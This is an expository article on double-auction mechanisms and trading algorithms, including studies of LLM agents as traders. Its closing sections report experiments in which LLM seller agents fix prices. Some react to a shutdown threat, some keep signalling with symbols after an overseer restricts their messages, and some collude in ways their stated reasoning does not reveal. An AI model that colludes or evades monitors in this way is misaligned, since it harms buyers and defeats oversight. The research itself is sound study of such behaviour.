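McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, found a rule for several traders on each side that makes honest offers everyone's best strategy and gives up at most one trade. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, set out its steps. The program sorts the offers as before and counts the k pairs in which the bid is at least the ask. It then averages the bid and ask of the first pair in which the bid is below the ask to get a trial price.

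1. If the trial price lies between the ask and the bid of the last successful pair, all k pairs trade at that price.
2. Otherwise the last successful pair does not trade. The other buyers pay that pair's bid, and the other sellers receive its ask.

In the delivery market, the first failed pair is 75 and 80, so the trial price is 77.5. It lies between 70 and 85, so both trades go ahead. The buyer at 85 can no longer save money by bidding 76. The trial price would still be 77.5, which is above that bid, so the buyer would miss a trade that would have gained it 7.5.

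Suppose the two lowest buyers value the delivery at 50 and 40 instead of 75 and 65. The trial price is the average of 50 and 80, or 65, which is below the 70 that the second seller needs. Only the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60 trade. The buyer pays 85, the seller gets 70, and the auctioneer keeps 15. A trade between the buyer at 85 and the seller at 70 would have added 15, so the total gain is 40 out of a possible 55. The buyer at 85 could trade by bidding above 100, but it would then pay 100.

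Because the rule drops the least valuable of the k trades, it never loses more than 1/k of the possible surplus. The auctioneer's share can be much larger. Suppose there are only two buyers, bidding 100 and 99, and two sellers, asking 0 and 1. There is no failed pair to supply a trial price, so the buyer at 100 pays 99, the seller at 0 receives 1, and the auctioneer keeps 98. Together the traders gain 2 out of a possible 198. Segal-Halevi and colleagues point out that traders who notice this may move to another marketplace.

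Their own mechanism, SBBA, leaves the auctioneer no surplus. It sets a single price, the lower of the bid in the last successful pair and the next seller's ask. If the ask is lower, all k pairs trade. If the bid is lower, the buyer who made it drops out, and a lottery excludes one of the k sellers. The lottery is necessary because if the mechanism always kept the sellers with the lowest asks, the others would understate their costs to be included.

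Neither rule is always better. In the market where McAfee's rule lost a trade, SBBA sets the price at 80 and keeps both trades. But suppose the seller at 80 leaves the original market. McAfee's trial price is then the average of 75 and 90, or 82.5, and both trades go ahead. SBBA sets the price at 85, and the buyer at 100 trades with one of the two cheap sellers at random, so the average gain from trade is 35 out of a possible 55.

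### How the loss shrinks as the market grows

In a larger market, a single offer is less likely to set the price, and a trader who shades too much is more likely to lose its place to a rival. Satterthwaite and Williams calculated the effect for the buyer's bid double auction, with m buyers and m sellers whose values and costs are spread evenly over the same range. In equilibrium each buyer bids m/(m + 1) of its value, which is half with one trader on each side, 80% with four and 92% with twelve. The table compares the share of the possible surplus lost in this auction, under the best possible mechanism, and under a fixed price in the middle of the range.

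| Traders on each side | Buyer's bid double auction | Best possible mechanism | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The fixed price encourages honest reports, but the mechanism uses only whether each report is above or below that price. If more buyers than sellers accept the price, a lottery decides which buyers trade, so a buyer who would gain 50 is as likely to miss out as one who would gain 1.

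Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved that in any equilibrium traders misreport by an amount that shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, while the inefficiency shrinks in proportion to 1/m². The inefficiency shrinks faster because misreporting prevents a trade only when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are close together. With twice as many traders, these lost trades are about half as common, and each wastes about half as much. This fits the table, where going from four traders on each side to eight cuts the loss from 1.7% to 0.4%. Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, showed that no plausible mechanism reduces the worst-case loss at a faster rate than the k-double auction does.

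A single auction can lose more than these averages. If the four buyers in the delivery market bid 80% of their values, they bid 80, 68, 60 and 52. The second bid is below the second seller's cost of 70, so the market loses 15 of its 55 in possible gains from trade, or 27%. In 1988 Steven Williams extended the limit on misreporting to markets with unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, and found that it depends on whichever side has fewer traders. Adding buyers to a market with 100 buyers and two sellers therefore does not improve the guarantee.

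An operator can bring more traders into each clearing by clearing less often, but traders then wait longer. Another drawback of frequent clearing is that a buyer risks less by bidding low, because it can try again in the next round if it misses a trade. The theory above leaves out this effect because it assumes a single auction.

### Language models in a sealed double auction

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten language models in double auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Copies of the same model took all six roles, and each made one sealed offer. In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers' values ranked and how the sellers' costs ranked. In another, they knew every exact value and cost. With the exact figures, the share of the possible surplus that the agents realised fell from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, from 94.6% to 64.1% for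 Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The submitted offers often ranked the right buyers and sellers together, but the buyers offered less than the sellers asked. In the delivery market, a buyer with a value of 85 who knows the seller's cost is 70 might bid 71, while the seller, who knows the buyer's value, asks 84. In private talks they could then make new offers, but in a sealed auction they lose the trade.

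Part of this loss comes from the pricing rule. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its own two offers, not at one price for the whole market. If everyone is honest, the buyer whose reservation price is 100 pays 80, but it could cut this to 73 by bidding 76. With a single midpoint price, the same bid would save it only 2. An operator who uses language models as traders should therefore set one price for all trades and keep reservation prices private.

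A strategy-proof rule may not be enough to make LLM agents honest. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, 2026) compared free negotiation with central mechanisms that match agents by their reported preferences. The central mechanisms generally gave more stable and efficient results, and the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But the models did not always report more truthfully under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under a mechanism that is not.

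### Matching requests to language models

Sorting bids and asks works only if the goods are interchangeable. With language models, the choice of agent matters, because an agent that has handled the earlier turns of a conversation can reuse its stored computation, known as the KV cache, to answer the next turn faster and more cheaply. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a periodic double auction for this case. A central hub collects requests and closes the batch when, for example, it has 16 or the oldest has waited 10 milliseconds. For every pairing of client and agent, the hub predicts the answer's quality, delay and cost, and subtracts the cost from the answer's value to the client to get the surplus. It then chooses the set of matches with the highest total surplus.

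Suppose each of two agents can take one request, and the possible matches would create these surpluses:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 10 | 8 |
| Client B | 9 | 2 |

The hub gives agent 1 to client B and agent 2 to client A, for a total gain of 17. Taking the best single match first would give agent 1 to client A and leave client B with agent 2, for a total of 12. Each client pays its agent's cost plus any loss its presence causes the other clients. Client B pays an extra 2, because without it client A would have had agent 1 and gained 10 instead of 8. Client A pays nothing extra, because client B gains 9 with or without client A.

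Clients have no reason to misstate their values under this rule, and their payments always cover the agents' costs. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because Liu and colleagues assume that the agents' costs are honest, so only the clients have private information in this double auction. The hub calculates the agents' costs from token counts and the price per token, but the proof does not rule out a provider setting its price above its true cost.

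Liu and colleagues compared IEMAS with four learned routing methods and random assignment, using small Llama and Qwen models on three sets of questions. The table shows IEMAS and the best alternative on each measure. Delay is the time until the first word of the answer, and cost is in the system's own units.

| Test | Stored computation reused (IEMAS / best rival) | Average cost (IEMAS / best rival) | Delay in milliseconds (IEMAS / best rival) |
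|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (CoQA) | 80.2% / 53.1% | 6.94 / 9.53 | 355 / 342 |
| Long texts (QuAC) | 63.6% / 48.8% | 15.87 / 15.37 | 162 / 189 |
| Reasoning over several texts (HotpotQA) | 8.9% / 5.4% | 28.69 / 34.18 | 284 / 372 |

IEMAS has an advantage, but it is smaller than the paper's headline figures of a 35% lower cost and answers up to 2.9 times as fast. The cost figure comes from CoQA, but it should have compared IEMAS with a cheaper rival, against which the saving is 27%. The speed figure matches the gap to the slowest rival on QuAC, where random assignment was only 17% slower than IEMAS. IEMAS did best on cost when conversations had several turns, which is when an agent's stored computation is most useful.

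To work out the payments, the hub also has to solve the matching problem again for each client with that client left out, which takes too long in a large market. Liu and colleagues therefore split the market into groups of similar agents, each with its own hub. In a simulation with 100 agents and 200 requests, this cut the computing time sharply and reduced the total surplus only slightly. The grouping has to account for both agents and requests. When the researchers grouped only one side, too many clients competed for the most capable agents and the surplus fell.

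## Continuous double auctions and the agents that trade in them

In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can send bids and asks at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet. Most large stock and futures exchanges work this way.

### The order book

The exchange keeps a list of unfilled offers called the order book, with the highest bid and the lowest ask at the top. The gap between those two prices is the spread. A new bid below the lowest ask, or a new ask above the highest bid, joins the book, where its owner can usually cancel it. Any other new offer trades at once with the best standing offer on the other side, at that standing offer's price. A buyer who bids 86 when the best ask is 84 therefore pays 84.

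Suppose that these six orders arrive in the delivery market:

| Order | Best bid afterwards | Best ask afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 75 bids 66 | 66 | None | Joins the book |
| Seller at 80 asks 84 | 66 | 84 | Joins the book |
| Buyer at 100 bids 86 | 66 | None | Trade at 84, surplus 20 |
| Seller at 70 asks 76 | 66 | 76 | Joins the book |
| Seller at 60 asks 74 | 66 | 74 | Joins the book |
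| Buyer at 85 bids 77 | 66 | 76 | Trade at 74, surplus 25 |

The trade at 84 is inefficient. The seller at 80 got the job only because no other seller was in the book when the buyer at 100 arrived, and the seller at 70 could have done it for 10 less. The two trades produce a surplus of 45 out of a possible 55. If the seller at 70 later lowers its ask to 74 and the buyer at 75 accepts, the total rises to 50. A periodic auction that cleared the same six orders together would match the buyers at 100 and 85 with the sellers at 60 and 70, for the full surplus of 55. The price would be 76.5, so the buyer at 100 would pay less than 84, but it would have to wait for the auction to clear.

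### From students to random numbers

These rules don't guarantee a sensible price. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, the economist Vernon Smith (1962) tested whether people would find one anyway. In the first of his ten classroom experiments, 11 buyers and 11 sellers each got a card with a private reservation price between $0.75 and $3.25. They called out bids and asks, and each could trade one unit. After a few minutes Smith closed the market and reopened it with the same cards. The reservation prices on the cards implied that supply and demand would balance at $2.00, with six trades, but none of the traders knew this.

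The average price rose from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the fifth. Smith measured scatter as the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, and it fell from 11.8% to 3.5% of that price. Traders whose reservation prices should have kept them out of the market almost never traded. The cards would have allowed 11 trades with no gain if every buyer had dealt with the seller who had the same reservation price.

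Prices did not always settle where theory predicted. When every seller had the same cost of $3.10, prices stayed about $0.20 above it. Smith then repeated that design with cash payments, including a few cents for each trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. When he let only sellers call out prices, the average ended below the predicted level because buyers who had overpaid in the first period refused high asks afterwards. Smith concluded that even small markets tend towards the competitive price if all offers and trades are public and nobody colludes. Later, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices still converged when traders were told everyone's values and costs, but not when some traders had market power.

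Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that chose prices at random, except that no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask below its cost. These markets still came close to 100% efficiency. The delivery market shows why. If the best ask is 80, the buyer at 100 bids at random between 0 and 100 and reaches it 20% of the time. The buyer at 85 reaches it about 6% of the time, and the buyers at 75 and 65 never do. The ban on losses makes the buyers with the highest values the most likely to trade, even though the traders have no intelligence.

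The result depends partly on what the exchange does with outstanding offers after a trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the result and traced it to an overlooked assumption in the market's rules. In Gode and Sunder's market, each trade cancelled every other outstanding offer, so traders started again from an empty book.

High efficiency also does not guarantee competitive prices. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from the competitive one when supply and demand are not mirror images. Suppose one buyer at 100 faces several sellers who each have a cost of 70. Competition should push the price down to about 70. Random sellers never ask less than 70 and nearly always ask more, and they do not learn, so the gap never closes. Smith's paid students closed this kind of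 gap within three periods.

### How trading programs set their prices

Cliff and Bruten added a simple form of learning to the random traders and called the result ZIP, for zero-intelligence-plus. Each ZIP trader has a limit price λ, which is its value or cost, and a profit margin μ. It quotes

p = λ × (1 + μ)

The margin is positive for a seller and negative for a buyer. After each offer in the market, the trader notes the price q and whether anyone accepted it. A seller raises its margin if a trade took place above its own price. If it still has something to sell, it lowers its margin when a seller accepts a bid below its price, or when a rival's ask below its price finds no taker. Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules. The price moves only part of the way each time:

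new p = p + β × (τ − p)

where τ is a target close to q and β is a learning rate, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose that the seller at 70 is quoting 84 when another seller accepts a bid of 76. With β = 0.3 and a target of 76, its price drops to 81.6 and its margin from 20% to about 17%. A further term smooths out sudden changes.

Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut's belief method, from *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, instead estimates how likely each possible price is to succeed. For a seller considering an ask of a, the estimate is

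belief(a) = (T + B)/(T + B + R)

where T is the number of recent asks at a or higher that buyers accepted, B the number of recent bids at a or higher, and R the number of recent asks at a or lower that failed. The seller then picks the ask with the highest expected profit, which is belief(a) multiplied by the difference between a and its cost. Suppose that buyers recently accepted asks of 74, 76 and 78, that other asks of 76, 79 and 82 failed, and that the recent bids were 72, 75 and 77. The seller at 70 would calculate:

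| Ask | Estimated chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 76 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 78 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

The seller therefore asks 76. The calculation treats each ask as the seller's only chance to trade. In 2002 IBM researchers published an extension, GDX, that also counts what the trader could earn in the time remaining.

The third widely used algorithm, Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), comes from Perukrishnen Vytelingum's 2006 doctoral thesis. An AA trader estimates the competitive price p̂ by averaging recent trades, giving the latest ones the most weight. It also has an aggressiveness r between −1 and 1. At 0 it aims to trade at p̂, at 1 it will go all the way to its limit, and at −1 it holds out for an extremely good price. For a buyer whose limit λ is above p̂, the simplest version of the target when r is positive is

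τ = p̂ + r × (λ − p̂)

The buyer accepts any ask at or below its target. Otherwise it raises the best bid by a third of the distance to the target. If p̂ is 77.5 and r is 0.2, a buyer with a limit price of 100 has a target of 82, and when the best bid is 70 it bids 74. If it then sees a trade at 79, it calculates that an aggressiveness of 0.067 would have given that price as its target. It moves r halfway to that value, to 0.133, which lowers the target to 80.5. In the full version, the target follows a curve, and the trader adjusts the curve's shape to how widely recent prices have varied, measured with a version of Smith's measure.

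### Agents against people, and against one another

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment at IBM that was the first to put people and trading agents in the same laboratory market. The agents used modified versions of ZIP and the belief method, and they consistently made significantly larger gains than the people. This surprised the researchers, because markets of only people and markets of only agents had both come close to perfect efficiency. Trading in the mixed market also continued far from the competitive price instead of converging on it. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reports similar contests in which AA dominated.

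These contests may have exaggerated the agents' skill at choosing prices. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, attributed the agents' lead mainly to speed, and possibly to an artificial design in which all traders received their orders at the same time. When the reviewers released orders gradually, the agents were no longer clearly better. *Interaction of Human and Artificial Agents on Double Auction Markets* found that adding agents did not always make the market more efficient, although people traded more efficiently when they knew that agents were present.

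Later tests also changed the ranking of the algorithms. In 2015 Daniel Vach found that AA beat GDX and ZIP in some mixtures of the three, while GDX won in others. That led Cliff to run more than 3.4 million simulated market sessions, reported in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. The sessions used varying mixtures of AA, ZIP, random traders and an even simpler program called Shaver, which beats the best price in the book by one cent whenever it can do so without a loss. AA did well when supply and demand stayed fixed or changed in occasional jumps, but badly when the competitive price moved continuously. When that price followed the history of a real asset, AA always earned less than simpler strategies.

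Cliff attributes this to researchers who kept copying Smith's experimental design and came to build agents that suited it. AA's price estimate probably adds to the problem because it relies on past trades. If each trade counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it and the price rises by 1 with every trade, the estimate settles about 9 below the latest price. Shaver uses only the current order book, so it has no such lag. A designer should therefore test a trading agent on moving prices and against the mixture of rivals it is likely to meet.

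### The race to be first

Speed is valuable in a continuous auction because the exchange processes orders one at a time. Suppose a trading firm is offering a share at 78 when public news raises its value to 85. The firm tries to cancel its ask while nine rivals try to buy at 78. If all ten are equally fast, the firm cancels in time only one time in ten, and otherwise it loses 7. It has to quote a wider spread to all its customers to cover such losses.

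Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described this race in 2015, using two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices move together over minutes but not over milliseconds, so the first trader to react to a change in one can profit from the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed, so faster equipment had only changed who won it.

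Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at one price. A trader 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the firm quoting the ask could cancel it before the clearing. Even if it did not, its rivals would have to outbid one another for the ask, which would push the price up towards 85.

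Batching has drawbacks too. In 2017 Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu showed that more frequent auctions let traders react sooner to news but make them trade less in each one, because another is coming soon. If news comes on a schedule, the auctions should follow that schedule, but if it comes at random, they may need to be much more frequent than the news. Du and Zhu estimated that an auction every few seconds or minutes could improve trading in small companies' shares, which attract few investors and little news. Batching also makes it harder to buy goods that are useful only together. In a continuous market, a buyer who needs both a delivery and a warehouse slot can see both asks before it commits, but in a batch it has to bid for both without knowing whether either bid will succeed.

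Batches of a tenth of a second would remove most of the advantage one fast program has over another, but they would still be too short for a language model to respond in. An LLM agent would need longer intervals or a proxy program, as in an English or Dutch auction.

### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of speed by giving the agents turns. It repeated Smith's first experiment with three language models that have since been superseded. In each of five rounds of up to 300 turns, the program picked an agent at random each turn from those that had not yet traded and let it post an offer. Each offer had to improve on the best one in the book, and trades took place at the price of the standing offer. The table compares averages over ten runs with the results from Smith's students.

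| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Scatter of prices in round 5 | Efficiency in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prediction | 6 | $2.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices converged steadily. The main problem was that the models usually improved the best offer by a single cent, as Shaver does. Shaver can do well when other traders close the gap, but a market full of Shavers stalls, because closing a $1 spread one cent at a time takes about 100 orders. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the spread was almost zero, and its efficiency fell as low as 36% in one round. GPT-5.4 mini did better partly because nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than $0.25. Struski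 and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have allowed more trades.

The first offer also influenced the agents too much. When one side of the market made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their own reservation price, which gave up all their profit. They could have asked for more and conceded later without losing anything. A simple program that starts with a healthy margin and adjusts it, as ZIP does, avoids both mistakes and costs far less to run.

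### Sellers who can talk to one another

Smith's markets depended on the absence of collusion. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave LLM sellers a way to collude. Five sellers, each with a cost of 80, traded with five buyers who each valued the good at 100. Every agent could trade one unit in each of 30 rounds. The market cleared once per round, although the paper calls it continuous, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. In most sessions sellers could also send one another a message each round, but nobody told them to use the messages to fix prices.

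The researchers varied two other conditions. In some sessions, a message from the chief executive warned sellers that the company would decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins. In others, an overseer program read the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all later messages to five characters. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 and a rough estimate of the number of trades, which is the sellers' total profit divided by their average profit per trade.

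| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and profit warning | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, profit warning and overseer | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

Messages raised the price by about 3, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The profit warning raised it by nearly 6 more. The overseer lowered the price on its own but made no difference once sellers had received the warning. Some sellers whose messages it had restricted still tried to coordinate by sending symbols such as a downward arrow. Sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet settled for lower prices than those running GPT-4.1.

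Sellers who could talk earned less in total than those who could not, because they held out for high prices and missed trades. Each missed trade wasted a surplus of 20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared, so most of the damage came from lost trades rather than the higher price.

It is also hard to tell how much of the price increase was collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price, but with five buyers at 100 and five sellers at 80, any price from 80 to 100 balances supply and demand. A seller who undercuts the others gains nothing if all five can sell anyway. The profit warning, an instruction to each seller to protect its own margin, could also have raised prices without any agreement. A clearer test would have five sellers and four buyers. Competition should then push the price down to 80, and sellers could keep it higher only by holding back.

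Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reran Agrawal and colleagues' market with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, and found the same weakness in the design. The rerun kept both the messages and the profit warning. After 20 rounds, only one of five sessions was trading above 92, at 97.13, while the others were between 86.68 and 90.50. Cahyono then ran ten more rounds, either withdrawing the warning or erasing the sellers' memories and messages. The price did not move in any session. Even sellers with no memory matched the last price in the public record of trades, so identical, stable prices do not prove that sellers have a secret agreement.

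Struski and colleagues raise a similar doubt about two other supposed signs of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat repeated one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between sellers, but agents in Struski and colleagues' market constantly made such small moves even though they could not send messages. Two of the three models there also traded above the competitive price. An investigator therefore needs to compare suspected colluders with the same model in a market where it cannot communicate.

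Messages between agents can be more direct evidence of collusion. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded in sealed batches over eight rounds and could write to one another. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning, and some arranged their offers privately with a buyer. The share of games that another language model judged seriously collusive ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4, both now old. The judge scored what the agents wrote, so these figures do not measure how much prices rose. The experiment suggests that clearing in batches, which removes most of the reward for speed, does not stop sellers from making agreements.

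More sellers make collusion harder, at least in a simpler setting than a double auction. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices repeatedly. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds.

An operator cannot rely on reading the agents' reasoning to catch collusion. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes a comparison in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and there are few studies of LLM agents trading with one another in a live market.
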